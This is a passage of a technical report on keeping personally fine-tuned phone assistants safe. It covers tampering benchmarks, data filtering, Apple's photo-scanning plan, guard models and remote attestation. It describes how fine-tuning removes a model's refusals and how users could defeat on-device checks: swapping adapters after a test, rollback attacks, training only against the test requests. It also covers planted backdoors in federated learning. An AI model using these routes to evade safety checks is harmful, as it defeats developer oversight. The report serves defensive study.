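TamperBench measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. It tried 40 training settings for each combination of model and tampering method, and kept the most harmful result that reduced the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth (from 45% to 40.5%, for example). Without this limit, the test could count a model as dangerous when it was too damaged to help anyone. Fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-8B for maximum harmfulness cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

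Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Among ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Most of the tests used models of up to eight billion weights. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after harmful LoRA training, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight version, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model from tampering.

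Of the five hardened versions, only TAR clearly lowered the worst score, by 0.12. But before any tampering, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got many more answers wrong. A developer would be unlikely to put such a model on a phone.

CRL, a method that extends circuit breaking, is more interesting for personal adapters because it modestly reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, the kind of accident an honest user is most likely to have. After harmless fine-tuning, the average score was 0.26 for the CRL model and 0.35 for the ordinary one, with no loss of general knowledge. Both figures come from the most harmful settings the team tried, so a user who trained once with sensible settings might see less damage to either model. CRL made almost no difference against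 harmful fine-tuning, where the average score was 0.85 with or without it.

TamperBench also tested hardened models built for the study, using seven methods on three base models. None resisted the full set of attacks while remaining useful. Four of the methods, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, changed average harmfulness after deliberate attacks by at most 0.04 on the two models that already had safety training. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models to between 7% and 9%, yet average harmfulness after these attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made no difference on the other two models.

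The results were better against a weaker attack, a LoRA run of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Hossain and colleagues adjusted two defences to this attack, then searched again for the attack settings that worked best against the adjusted models. Booster, which simulates harmful training during the developer's own training, lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Short training runs with a few harmful examples are much closer to ordinary personal use than the strong attacks are, so the defences may be more useful on phones than their overall record suggests, though how much they help depends on the model.

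These defences offer little protection against a determined user. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) argues that even simple methods can defeat them. The user could also replace the hardened model with another.

### Missing knowledge and willingness

A model gives a harmful answer only if it has the necessary knowledge and a tendency to use it. Filtering the training data removes knowledge, while refusal training changes the tendency to use it. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar distinction to explain why filtering worked in their experiments but not in some others. Two other teams had removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from their training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's filtered models and found that they did not consistently resist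 fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

Deep Ignorance suggests that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because those facts appear in only a small share of documents. Toxic language and compliance with harmful requests don't require precise facts, so a model can learn them from many kinds of text. This hypothesis fits the results so far. It also suggests that personal data is much less likely to restore missing knowledge than to change a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests.

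Training on one person's data is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, because it involves so little text. Geyko and colleagues trained a model on an iPhone using one user's 405 reviews. Even if every review were 1,024 tokens long, they would total about 415,000 tokens, well under 1% of what the filtered models withstood, and hardly any of that text would concern dangerous biology. There are exceptions, such as a virologist who trains an assistant on years of laboratory notes. And for any user, filtering the original training data can't control what the assistant later reads in a document or on a web page.

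A model's refusals are much harder to protect, because even training on harmless personal data can weaken them. The developer can't simply prevent the model from changing how it answers, since that is often what the user wants from personalisation.

| Harm | What the model needs | Filtering the original training data | Hardening refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert advice on biological weapons from the model's own knowledge | Rare knowledge and willingness | Strong protection in tests, even after long fine-tuning | Weak against deliberate fine-tuning |
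| Help with a dangerous paper that the user supplies | Ability to read the paper, and willingness | Little protection | Weak against deliberate fine-tuning |
| Threats, scams or encouragement of self-harm | Common knowledge and willingness | Little protection | Weak against deliberate fine-tuning; some methods reduce accidental loss |

Many harms a phone assistant could cause belong in the last row. A developer can't remove the knowledge needed to write a cruel message without removing much of what the model knows about people. Cyberattacks are probably somewhere in between, because some techniques are specialised enough to filter out but much of the necessary skill is ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology, so their results don't show where the boundary lies.

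### Learning from one person without losing refusals

A base model for personal adapters has to keep its safeguards and still learn well from a user. TAR's objective has no term for how well the model learns. Its retain term preserves what the model can do before anyone fine-tunes it, but a model could score perfectly on that term and still learn poorly from new examples.

TAR may make learning harder. Qi and colleagues found that, in some of the attacks TAR had stopped, the first few training steps produced extremely large changes, which probably damaged the model. Starting with smaller steps, a common way to stabilise training, made the attacks much more reliable. It isn't clear whether harmless data would cause the same disruption. If it did, an honest user could end up with a broken assistant, while an attacker would adjust the settings and continue. Personal training would be especially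 vulnerable because it can be so short. The fine-tuned adapters in Augenstein and colleagues' comparison, for example, had only two training steps.

A developer could add the missing goal to the objective. Let d be some of a sample user's text, d′ other text by the same person, and train(θ, d) the weights after personal training on d. The additional term would be

λ_learn · E[ L_LM(train(θ, d), d′) ]

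This term is low if training on some of a person's writing helps the model predict the rest. The developer could also include train(θ, d) among the simulated attacks, so that the first term in TAR's objective would favour weights that keep their refusals after that training. The two goals may conflict, and each additional simulation requires more computation. O'Brien and colleagues had already left TAR out of their comparison, partly because it needed so much computation and was so delicate.

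TamperBench concentrates on defences built into the base model, because nobody can force a person who downloads an open model to use a safer training method or repair the model afterwards. But on a phone, the developer may supply the training software and could build such measures into it. For honest users, the base model would then only need to preserve any refusals those measures failed to protect.

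### Testing on real users' data

None of these studies tested hardened models on individual users' data. Tamirisa and colleagues focused on hazardous text and other training data an attacker might choose. For harmless fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, Qi and colleagues used general instructions and biology text, and TamperBench uses general or specialised datasets that many users might share but that don't represent any one person's habits.

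A suitable test would use several hundred people and two versions of the same assistant, one hardened and one not. For each person, researchers would train a LoRA adapter on each version, using the settings a phone would use. They would then measure how much better each adapted assistant predicts the person's other writing, how often it complies with harmful requests, and whether it has gained hazardous knowledge. They would also need to test both versions before personal training, since hardening may itself have made the assistant less capable or less willing to answer harmless questions.

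The results should show the share of users whose adapters fail as well as the average. If personal training raises the average attack success rate from 2% to 4%, every adapter might have become slightly less safe, or one in fifty might have lost all its refusals while the rest hardly changed. The developer could perhaps accept a small change in every adapter, but would still have to check each one if one in fifty failed completely.

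Researchers could begin with the Amazon reviews and Reddit posts that Augenstein and colleagues used, which are already grouped by author. But people wrote those texts for the public, and few would agree to publish their private messages. Volunteers could instead train both adapters and run the tests on their own phones, then send back only the scores.

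## Apple's 2021 photo-scanning plan and the limits of checks on a user's phone

A developer that can't see personal adapters could put a check on the phone, where the finished weights are. The check might test each new adapter or read each answer, and it might report what it finds. The best-documented plan for a check that sends reports off the phone is one Apple announced in August 2021. iPhones would compare users' photos with a list of known child sexual abuse images and alert Apple if enough of them matched. This is a form of client-side scanning, in which software on a person's device searches their content on behalf of someone else.

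The phone would have checked only photos about to be uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage service. A user could have avoided the check by turning that service off.

### Fingerprints and a hidden list

The phone would first use an algorithm called NeuralHash to turn each photo into a fingerprint, a short string of digits. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which should give the same result after someone crops or resizes a picture, whereas most hash algorithms give a completely different result if a single pixel changes. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a colour photo and its black-and-white copy, which share a fingerprint. NeuralHash could therefore find copies of known images, but it couldn't judge what a new photo showed.

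US law didn't allow Apple to hold the illegal images, so Apple planned to get their fingerprints from child-safety organisations. One was the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such material in the United States. A government might press an organisation to add the fingerprint of some other image, such as a photo of a protest. Apple therefore said it would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two organisations under different governments (*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, 2021). It would encrypt the list and ship the same copy to everyone as part of the operating system.

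The phone could not detect whether a photo matched. It would attach a file, called a safety voucher, to each upload. The voucher would contain the photo's fingerprint and a low-resolution copy, under two layers of encryption. Apple's server could remove the first layer only if the photo matched the list, and the second only once the account had passed a threshold number of matches.

The second layer relied on threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces that are useless until someone has enough of them. Suppose the key is 5 and the threshold is two. The phone picks a line that has height 5 at zero, such as y = 5 + 3x, and puts one point from it in each voucher. Lines through the single point (1, 8) can have any height at zero, so a server with only that point cannot narrow down the key. Only one line passes through both (1, 8) and (2, 11), so a server with both points can calculate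 that the key is 5. A higher threshold needs a curve with more coefficients. The phone would also send some dummy vouchers, so that Apple couldn't count the real matches in an account below the threshold.

If an account passed the threshold, Apple employees would look at the low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If these showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police.

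### One in a trillion

Apple compared 100 million innocent photos with the list and found three false matches. For its calculations, it assumed a higher error rate of one in a million and chose a threshold of 30 matches. It claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would then be below one in a trillion.

The arithmetic holds up if mistakes are independent. In a library of N photos, the expected number of false matches is λ = N/1,000,000, and the chance of at least 30 is

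Σ e^(−λ) · λᵏ/k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32 and so on

Even with five million photos, λ is 5 and the chance is about three in 100 trillion. But Apple overstated its safety margin. It called the assumed error rate two orders of magnitude more cautious than the measured one, but the assumed rate of one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate of three in 100 million.

The assumption that false matches are independent is more doubtful. People often take several pictures of the same thing, and a perceptual hash is meant to treat near-identical pictures alike, so one false match makes others more likely. Someone could also produce false matches on purpose. Apple planned to compare the low-resolution copies with the list again on its server, using a different hash, before its employees saw them.

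### From announcement to abandonment

The plan met immediate opposition. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* reports that the think tank's technology institute joined more than 90 other civil society organisations in urging Apple to abandon the plan.

NeuralHash was already in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system. On 18 August, a developer announced that he had extracted and rebuilt the algorithm, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Another person soon produced a collision, two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that it would use a different version of NeuralHash to detect abuse images.

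Within 48 hours of the code's publication, people had made several images that matched the fingerprint of a chosen picture and had released a tool for making more, according to *Bugs in our Pockets*, a report by 14 security researchers (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). To get an innocent user flagged, an attacker would still have needed fingerprints from the hidden list, at least 30 matching images in the victim's library, and a way past the second hash and Apple's reviewers. But the forged matches showed how quickly outsiders could break one component of the system once it was on people's phones.

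Apple postponed the launch in early September 2021, as *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection* noted, and abandoned the plan in December 2022. It gave fuller reasons in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a group that wanted Apple to search iCloud for abuse images. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's private photos would create new ways for thieves to steal data, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

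### The argument over scanning

Apple's second reason was close to the central argument of Abelson and colleagues. They accept that Apple used good cryptography, but argue that once every phone has a scanner, only a policy decision limits it to abuse images, and a software update would be enough to extend it from uploaded photos to every file on the phone. Apple promised to refuse any request to scan for other material, but Abelson and colleagues doubt that a company can keep such a promise in a country where it has employees or large sales.

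Their main precedent is Green Dam, software that China required on new computers from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. A bug in the software let any website take over the computer.

They also doubt that scanning would catch determined offenders. They cite an experiment in which almost invisible changes prevented perceptual hashing from detecting 99.9% of the tested images. Motivated groups can also switch to an app without a scanner, while most people stay on the app their friends use and continue to be scanned.

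Child-protection organisations point to the scale of the abuse. According to Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati*, reports of online child sexual abuse rose from one million in 2010 to more than 23 million in 2025. According to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to reinstate temporary rules for detecting child abuse online*, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, argues that scanning by companies helps identify offenders and rescue victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that compiles fingerprints of abuse images, considers matching images against them effective and compatible with privacy. Its head of policy told TechRadar, in *Chat Control*, that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake because the problem is so large.

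The child-protection case for scanning is strongest for known abuse images. Many offenders make no effort to evade detection, and Apple's design would have revealed almost nothing about anyone else. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, Pinkas, a cryptographer whose review Apple published, confirmed that all of an account's photo information would stay encrypted unless its matches reached the threshold. But report counts don't show how many cases led to a conviction or protected a child, and Abelson and colleagues reasonably ask for those figures before anyone extends scanning to phones. Sound cryptography also doesn't resolve their objection about what Apple might search for later.

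### The EU proposal in December 2026

European governments have had the same argument about private messages. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law, widely known as Chat Control, under which authorities could order a messaging company to scan its users' content. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that this included services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. Such a service would have to scan messages on the user's device. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament and eventually the member states rejected that part of the proposal.

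Temporary EU rules allow voluntary scanning until April 2028. They lapsed in April 2026, and the EU restored them in July after contested votes. The restored rules don't apply to encrypted messages, and bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that they rule out client-side scanning, which the earlier version had allowed.

The permanent law was still under negotiation in early December 2026. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search for known images, new images and grooming (an adult's attempts to win a child's trust to abuse them). Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and particular users, with approval in advance.

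The negotiators provisionally agreed in June to leave encrypted content out, but that is no longer certain. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, to drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages in the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December.

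The dispute over new images and grooming is especially relevant to language models because an assistant's safety filter, like a grooming detector, has to judge text it has never seen. Fingerprints can find only copies of known images. TechRadar describes an open letter in which more than 600 scientists say nobody can yet build a reliable detector of new material or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. If a filter wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages, someone who sent an assistant 50 harmless messages a day would get about one false alarm daily. If the filter reported these to the developer, a million such users would generate about a million false reports a day.

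### What the developer can trust

Whoever controls a phone can in principle replace a check that runs on it with a program that passes everything, give the check the wrong input, or ignore its verdict. For example, they could have it test a safe adapter and then run another one. A developer who receives only "pass" can't tell whether any of this has happened.

A user who can see whether an adapter passes a check can keep adjusting it until it does. Encrypting the verdict so that the phone can't read it, as Apple planned to do, would prevent this. But the user could still test one adapter and run another, and the phone would have to send the verdict to the developer.

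Phones are difficult to tamper with. An iPhone normally runs only an operating system that Apple has signed, and an ordinary user has neither the skill nor the motive to alter it.

A check that anyone can defeat may therefore still prevent most accidents. Suppose ten million people train adapters and 1% of them unknowingly remove their model's refusals. A check that detects 90% of these failures would protect 90,000 people. If another 1,000 people disable the check to misuse their models, the 90,000 are still protected. The developer can make a claim only about users who leave the check alone.

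Bypassing a check may also become easier over time. The first person to bypass it needs skill, but others can use that person's tool, as the published NeuralHash tool shows. The developer can respond with an update, but many Android phones stop receiving updates long before people stop using them.

If the developer puts the check in one app, a user can switch to another. A check in the operating system is harder to avoid, but Abelson and colleagues warn that it could monitor every app and, if it had a bug, expose the whole phone to attackers. A check in an enclave could give the developer better evidence that the right program ran.

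### What the user can trust

A user who does not tamper with the check must in turn trust the developer. With photo scanning, the risk was that someone would add new fingerprints to the list. An adapter test similarly uses a list of requests to give the model, and a developer could easily add more.

A personal adapter may have learned its owner's opinions, illnesses and relationships. Its response to a request such as "Write a message to my doctor" might reveal some of that, even though the training data never left the phone. If the developer sends enough different tests, reports of only "pass" or "fail" can also reveal a lot. Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2²⁰ possible combinations, enough to tell about a million people apart.

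Outsiders could inspect the list of harmful requests used to test an adapter's refusals, because most of those requests are legal to publish. Apple had to hide its image fingerprints, partly to keep offenders from learning which images were on its list, and the images themselves are illegal to publish. But publishing the test requests would let a user train an adapter to refuse exactly those requests and comply with others. The developer could still publish the list for honest users and accept that the test won't stop anyone else.

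The developer can avoid much of the privacy problem by using a check that only blocks. Apple's announcement included one for children's accounts in its Messages app. A classifier on the phone would blur sexually explicit images and warn the child before they viewed or sent one. Parents of children under 13 could also choose to be notified if the child went ahead after a second warning. Apple would learn nothing in either case. A false alarm would cause an unnecessary warning and perhaps a notification, which the parents could check by looking at the picture.

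For a personal adapter, the two kinds of check compare as follows.

| | Check that only blocks | Check that also reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer learns | Nothing | Whether an adapter failed, and possibly what the user wrote |
| Result of a false alarm | The user loses an answer or has to retrain | Other people may see private content or wrongly suspect the user |
| Result of extending the check | The assistant refuses more, which users may notice | The phone reveals more, which users may not notice |
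| Against a user who controls the phone | The user can bypass it | The user can bypass it or send false reports |

Abelson and colleagues say their analysis applies no matter who receives the alert, even when the phone warns only its owner. Part of it clearly does, since a blocking check can have bugs, a government can demand that it block political content, and an update can turn it into a reporting check. But they distinguish scanners that work against the user from antivirus programs and ad blockers, which protect the user. A local check that warns someone about their own adapter is much closer to an antivirus program.

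Reporting would also add little protection against the people a developer worries about most, since they can send false reports. It would mainly show how often honest users' adapters fail, which the developer can learn without knowing whose they are. Blocking without reporting is therefore the better default, though the developer may not discover that its training program is damaging thousands of adapters.

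### The cost of a filter on a phone

The usual way to block harmful answers is to add a guard model, a second language model that checks each request and answer and replaces unsafe answers with a refusal. This takes a lot of memory and computation for a phone. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding a guard to a Llama 3 model with a billion weights. The guard raised the share of safe answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 71% to 99%. But it doubled the memory needed and increased the computation for each token from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations. The user also has to wait, because the guard can't check an answer until the model has finished generating it.

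The team, all at the chip company Qualcomm, tried to teach the main model to behave as if the guard were there. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained 100 soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that the phone places before every request as if they were words. Training made the model's answer more likely if the guard judged it safe, and otherwise made a standard refusal more likely.

The aim was to minimise the total variation distance between the two systems' responses:

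D = ½ · Σ |p(r|x) − q(r|x)|

where p(r|x) is the probability that the model with the guard gives response r to request x, q(r|x) is the probability for the model with soft prompts, and the sum covers all possible responses. Suppose the guarded system refuses a request 90% of the time and gives one particular answer otherwise, while the other refuses 80% of the time. Then D = ½ · (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Alfarra and colleagues show that if someone scores every response between −1 and 1, the two systems' average scores differ by at most 2D. A small D therefore means that the soft prompts reproduce the guard's safety on those requests, including its mistakes.

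On a Gemma model with two billion weights and a Llama model with three billion, the soft prompts improved safety by 20% and added less than 10% to computation and less than 1% to memory use. The gain was just over 5% on prompts designed to trick a model into complying. The judge in these tests was a larger model from the same family as the guard, so it may have made some of the same mistakes.

The soft prompts also made the model somewhat less useful. On a phone with a recent Qualcomm chip, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 52.5% to 48.5%, and the share of instructions the model followed fell from 68.9% to 65.4%. A version trained with a different measure of distance followed 67.7% of instructions but scored only 45.1% in mathematics.

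Soft prompts may be a poor fit for personal adapters. They work only through the main model, and the team trained them for one set of weights. A personal adapter changes how the model responds to all its input, including the soft prompts, and the team didn't test the two together. A separate guard model needs far more computing resources, but the adapter doesn't change the guard's weights, so the guard can still catch harmful answers after the main model has stopped refusing harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues' filter for federated clients is also separate and much smaller, but it checks only the prompt.

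A phone could avoid most of the overhead by using the guard only after training. It could run 200 harmful requests through the new adapter overnight, save the answers, and then load the guard to check them, so the two models would not need to be in memory at the same time. At 20 tokens a second, generating 200 answers of 100 tokens each would take about 17 minutes. If too many were unsafe, the phone could keep the previous adapter and show the user the reason. This check would detect a general loss of refusals without sending anything to the developer, but it would not catch every harmful answer.

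## Remote attestation: Google's confidential servers and Android's AISeal

Remote attestation lets a device's hardware prove which program produced a result, which would give a developer better reason to believe a "pass" from someone's phone. It depends on an enclave, whose contents the rest of the device can't read or alter. The enclave may be an isolated area of a processor or a protected virtual machine, which is a separate simulated computer. Google already uses attestation to let phones check its servers. Checking personal adapters would require the reverse, with the phone proving to the developer which program it ran.

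### Measuring, signing and comparing

When the hardware loads a program into an enclave, it computes a hash of the code, called the program's measurement. Unlike Apple's NeuralHash, this hash changes completely if even one character of the code changes, so it identifies one exact version of the program.

Suppose a phone wants to check a server before uploading data. It sends the server a random number, called a challenge. The enclave answers with

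(m, c, K) and Sign(m, c, K)

where m is the measurement, c the challenge and K a public key. Anyone can use K to encrypt a message, but only the program in the enclave can decrypt it. The hardware makes the signature with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer has endorsed. As Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, explain, the phone can confirm the endorsement through a chain of certificates or by contacting an attestation service.

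The phone then checks that a genuine chip signed the report and that c is the number the phone just sent, since the server could otherwise replay an old report. It also compares m with a published reference value. If the source code is public, outsiders can build the program and confirm that the reference value belongs to that code. The phone encrypts its data with K only if all these checks pass. A server running any other program has a different measurement, so it never receives anything it can decrypt.

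A match shows which program is running but not whether it's any good, so somebody still has to read the source code.

### Phones that check Google's server

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system in which phones upload encrypted data that only approved programs can process. Google first reported using it to find new words that people have started typing in Gboard, without learning anyone's private ones. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) explains that each phone saves typed words that aren't in its dictionary, encrypts them and uploads them with an access policy, a list of the only processing steps allowed to decrypt them.

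A program called the ledger, which runs in an enclave, holds the decryption keys. It releases a key only to a program that the access policy names and that runs in a properly configured enclave. Before uploading anything, the phone verifies the ledger's attestation report. It also checks that the ledger's program and the access policy appear in a tamper-resistant public log, so Google can't secretly use a special version for one person.

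For new words, the policy allows two steps. The first limits how many words each phone can contribute and adds up some of the counts. The second combines the counts, adds noise and drops every word whose count falls below a threshold. Google's analysts see only the final list. With a threshold of 1,000, a new slang word typed on 40,000 phones would stay on the list, and a surname typed on three would be dropped.

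Under Google's previous method, each phone added noise to its data before uploading it. This gave an ε of 10 per phone per day against a server that looked at individual uploads, which means one phone's data could make a result up to 22,000 times more likely. The method also took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users. The enclave system has an ε of ln 3 per phone per week, so one phone's data can make a result at most three times more likely. It found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Van Overveldt and Ramage expected Google to extend the system to training Gboard's models, and Google has since moved that training into enclaves.

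Even an approved program can reveal one phone's value if the server can run it as often as it likes. The three phones in the earlier example held 4, 7 and −2. If the program always added the same noise of 20, a run with all three phones would give 29 and a run without C would give 31. The difference, −2, is C's value. Adding fresh noise each time wouldn't help much, because the server could average it out over many runs. The ledger therefore records every analysis and blocks repeats. Google runs copies of the ledger on several machines because the keys would be lost if the only copy crashed.

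An operator might try to get around the record by restoring an older copy, called a rollback attack. Takagi and Hasegawa propose having a random sample of phones check the server's record in each round of training. The server can't choose which phones check, so even if it controls some of them, a forged record would get through only about once in 100 million attempts.

The guarantee still depends on the chip. Eichner and colleagues argue that users' privacy is safe if either the enclave hardware works as its manufacturer promises or nobody has compromised the rest of the system. They exclude physical attacks on the hardware, for which they say there is no known remedy, and side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing or patterns of memory use.

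### What Android can attest

A developer checking a personal adapter would want to know that the phone started from the approved base model and used the approved training program and settings. The phone's report could contain hashes of the program, the base model and the finished adapter. The adapter's hash would identify it later without revealing its weights.

Android already has some of what this requires. The Android Open Source Project's *VM Remote Attestation* describes how a protected virtual machine on a phone can prove to a third party what it is running. The machine's report includes the third party's challenge, hashes of the loaded software, and a field showing whether every stage of start-up ran in normal mode rather than, for example, debugging mode. A developer could run a training program in such a machine and check the report, though the program would have to work within the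 machine's restricted environment.

On 7 October 2026, Google announced AISeal, a more ambitious use of protected virtual machines. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) had listed it in May as part of Android 17. AISeal creates a vault for the personal data that an assistant needs, such as messages and calendar entries. Ang and Jiang's *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (2026) says that Google designed AISeal to protect this data even if an attacker took over the phone's main operating system.

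The design can accommodate databases of personal information, language models and agents that combine the two. Several services can share one vault to save memory and battery, with internal controls on what each can access. Outbound controls are meant to let only the final answer leave. For example, an assistant could summarize someone's calendar inside the vault, and the main operating system would receive the summary but not the original entries. The summary itself may still contain private information.

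Most of this doesn't exist yet. According to the Arabic-language report *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق* from Sada El-Balad, Google has begun rolling out the protected storage but hasn't named the phones that have it. Running models and agents inside the vault is planned, but there is no date for it. Google is also working on giving the vault direct access to the phone's AI accelerator, the part of the chip that runs models efficiently. MediaTek has announced support for AISeal in one of its chips, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips will support it too, but a phone with a compatible chip doesn't necessarily run its assistant in the vault.

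AISeal protects the user's data from other software on the phone. Google hasn't announced training as a use for AISeal, so it currently has no training to attest. It could become a good place to train and test adapters, but it would first need to support local inference, since a safety test has to run the model.

### A test on federated clients

Some researchers have tried attesting training itself, although not for language models. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built Sentinel, a system that lets a federated server check how each client produced its update. They designed it with military devices in mind, because an attacker might take over a client's software partway through training.

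Sentinel adds monitoring code to the training program. A recorder in the device's enclave logs the order in which parts of the program run and how the program uses important values, including the data, the weights and the training settings. At the end of the round, the enclave signs a hash of the log, the update and the server's challenge. The server rejects the update if, for example, the program jumped to unexpected code or the weights changed when no training step should have changed them.

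The team simulated a federation of 100 clients that trained small image classifiers for 30 rounds. They planted backdoors either by redirecting the program to a malicious training routine or by replacing the honest update with a malicious one. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, in percent, when each client had pictures from only half of the categories. FLTrust is a defence that compares each update with one the server trained itself.

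| Attack and dataset | Plain averaging | Krum | FLTrust | Sentinel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redirected program, clothing pictures | 18.4 | 99.5 | 49.5 | 0 |
| Redirected program, small photos | 38.5 | 99.9 | 28.3 | 0 |
| Replaced update, clothing pictures | 70.5 | 99.8 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Replaced update, small photos | 67.8 | 99.9 | 26.5 | 0 |

Sentinel also scored 0% in the four tests where every client had pictures from all categories. Zhang and colleagues report that Sentinel gave the highest accuracy against attacks meant to make the model worse at everything, but in their own figures it did so in only five of eight tests. The median beat it in the other three, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Two Krum figures that also beat Sentinel look implausibly high and may be mistakes.

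To measure the overhead, the team ran the training on small, cheap Raspberry Pi computers. Attestation added between 8.7% and 20% to the training time and less than 1% to memory use. The server needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to verify a report. If training an adapter on a phone had the same overhead, the 1.74-hour run that Geyko and colleagues measured on an iPhone would take about two hours, but nobody has tested this with a model of that size.

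The team tested Sentinel on exactly the kinds of interference it records, which makes the perfect scores less surprising. A client could also load harmful examples before training starts and then run the program correctly. Sentinel makes the data read-only once the program has loaded it, so nobody can swap it during training, but the server has no access to the data and cannot check whether it was harmful to begin with.

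### A perfect report for an unsafe adapter

The same gap matters even more for personal adapters, because training on harmless data can remove a model's refusals. If a phone repeated Guo and colleagues' training on 100 everyday instructions inside an enclave, it would produce a valid attestation report for a model that had lost most of its refusals.

Attested training would still be worth something. A developer could add refusal examples to every training run and know that the user hadn't taken them out. But the developer also needs to know whether they worked, and for that the enclave has to test the finished adapter. The test could go as follows:

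1. The developer publishes a test program and its hash. The program includes the base model, a way to draw harmful requests from a large collection, and a guard model to judge the answers.
2. The phone starts the program in a protected virtual machine and gives it the adapter.
3. The adapted model answers the requests, and the guard model labels each answer safe or unsafe.
4. The program deletes the answers and releases a signed statement containing its own hash, the adapter's hash, the developer's challenge and either "pass" or "fail".

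Google's word-discovery system has much the same structure, with private data going into a published program and only a limited result coming out.

### What 300 requests can establish

The arithmetic is the same as for testing a sample of generated adapters, except that p is now the share of such requests that one adapted model would comply with. If p is 1%, the chance that the model complies with none of 300 randomly drawn requests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If it complies with none of the 300, the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. For a test of n requests, this upper limit on p is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 requests. At the speed assumed earlier for an overnight test, the phone would need 25 minutes to generate 300 answers and more than four hours for 3,000.

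Allowing no failures at all may be too strict. Guo and colleagues' Llama model complied with 6.2% of harmful requests before any further training, so it would have about a one in 200 million chance of passing a test of 300 requests. A better test would be whether personal training has made the model comply much more often than the base model. For this Llama model, the developer might allow up to 30 failures in 300.

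| Share of harmful requests the model complies with | Chance of passing if no failures are allowed | Chance of passing with up to 30 failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 4.9% | Almost 100% |
| 6.2% (Llama before training) | Almost 0% | More than 99% |
| 12% | Almost 0% | 16% |
| 44.8% (Llama after 5,000 examples with LoRA) | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The looser test would reliably detect a model that had lost most of its refusals, but passing it would show only that the rate was below about 13%. A developer that wants a stronger guarantee has to start with a safer base model.

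These limits hold only for requests like those in the test, so a test of plain requests gives little assurance about reworded ones or backdoors. The limits also depend on the guard model labeling every answer correctly.

Users could also repeat the test until their adapter passes. An adapter with a p of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing the strict test once, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts if the requests are new each time. The developer could limit attempts by issuing each phone only one challenge a day. This would be safer than a counter on the phone, which a user might reset with a rollback attack.

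An enclave can at least stop users from training an adapter to refuse just the test requests. The developer could encrypt the requests and release the key only to the attested test program. But then the user couldn't see what the developer is asking the adapter, which was one of the objections to Apple's hidden list. An independent auditor could inspect the requests, though the user would have to trust the auditor.

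### What one bit reveals

A single pass or fail can reveal little of what a user has written. A pass is barely informative if most people pass. If 1% of adapters fail, a fail narrows ten million users down to 100,000, and people may wrongly take it as evidence that the user wanted a dangerous model.

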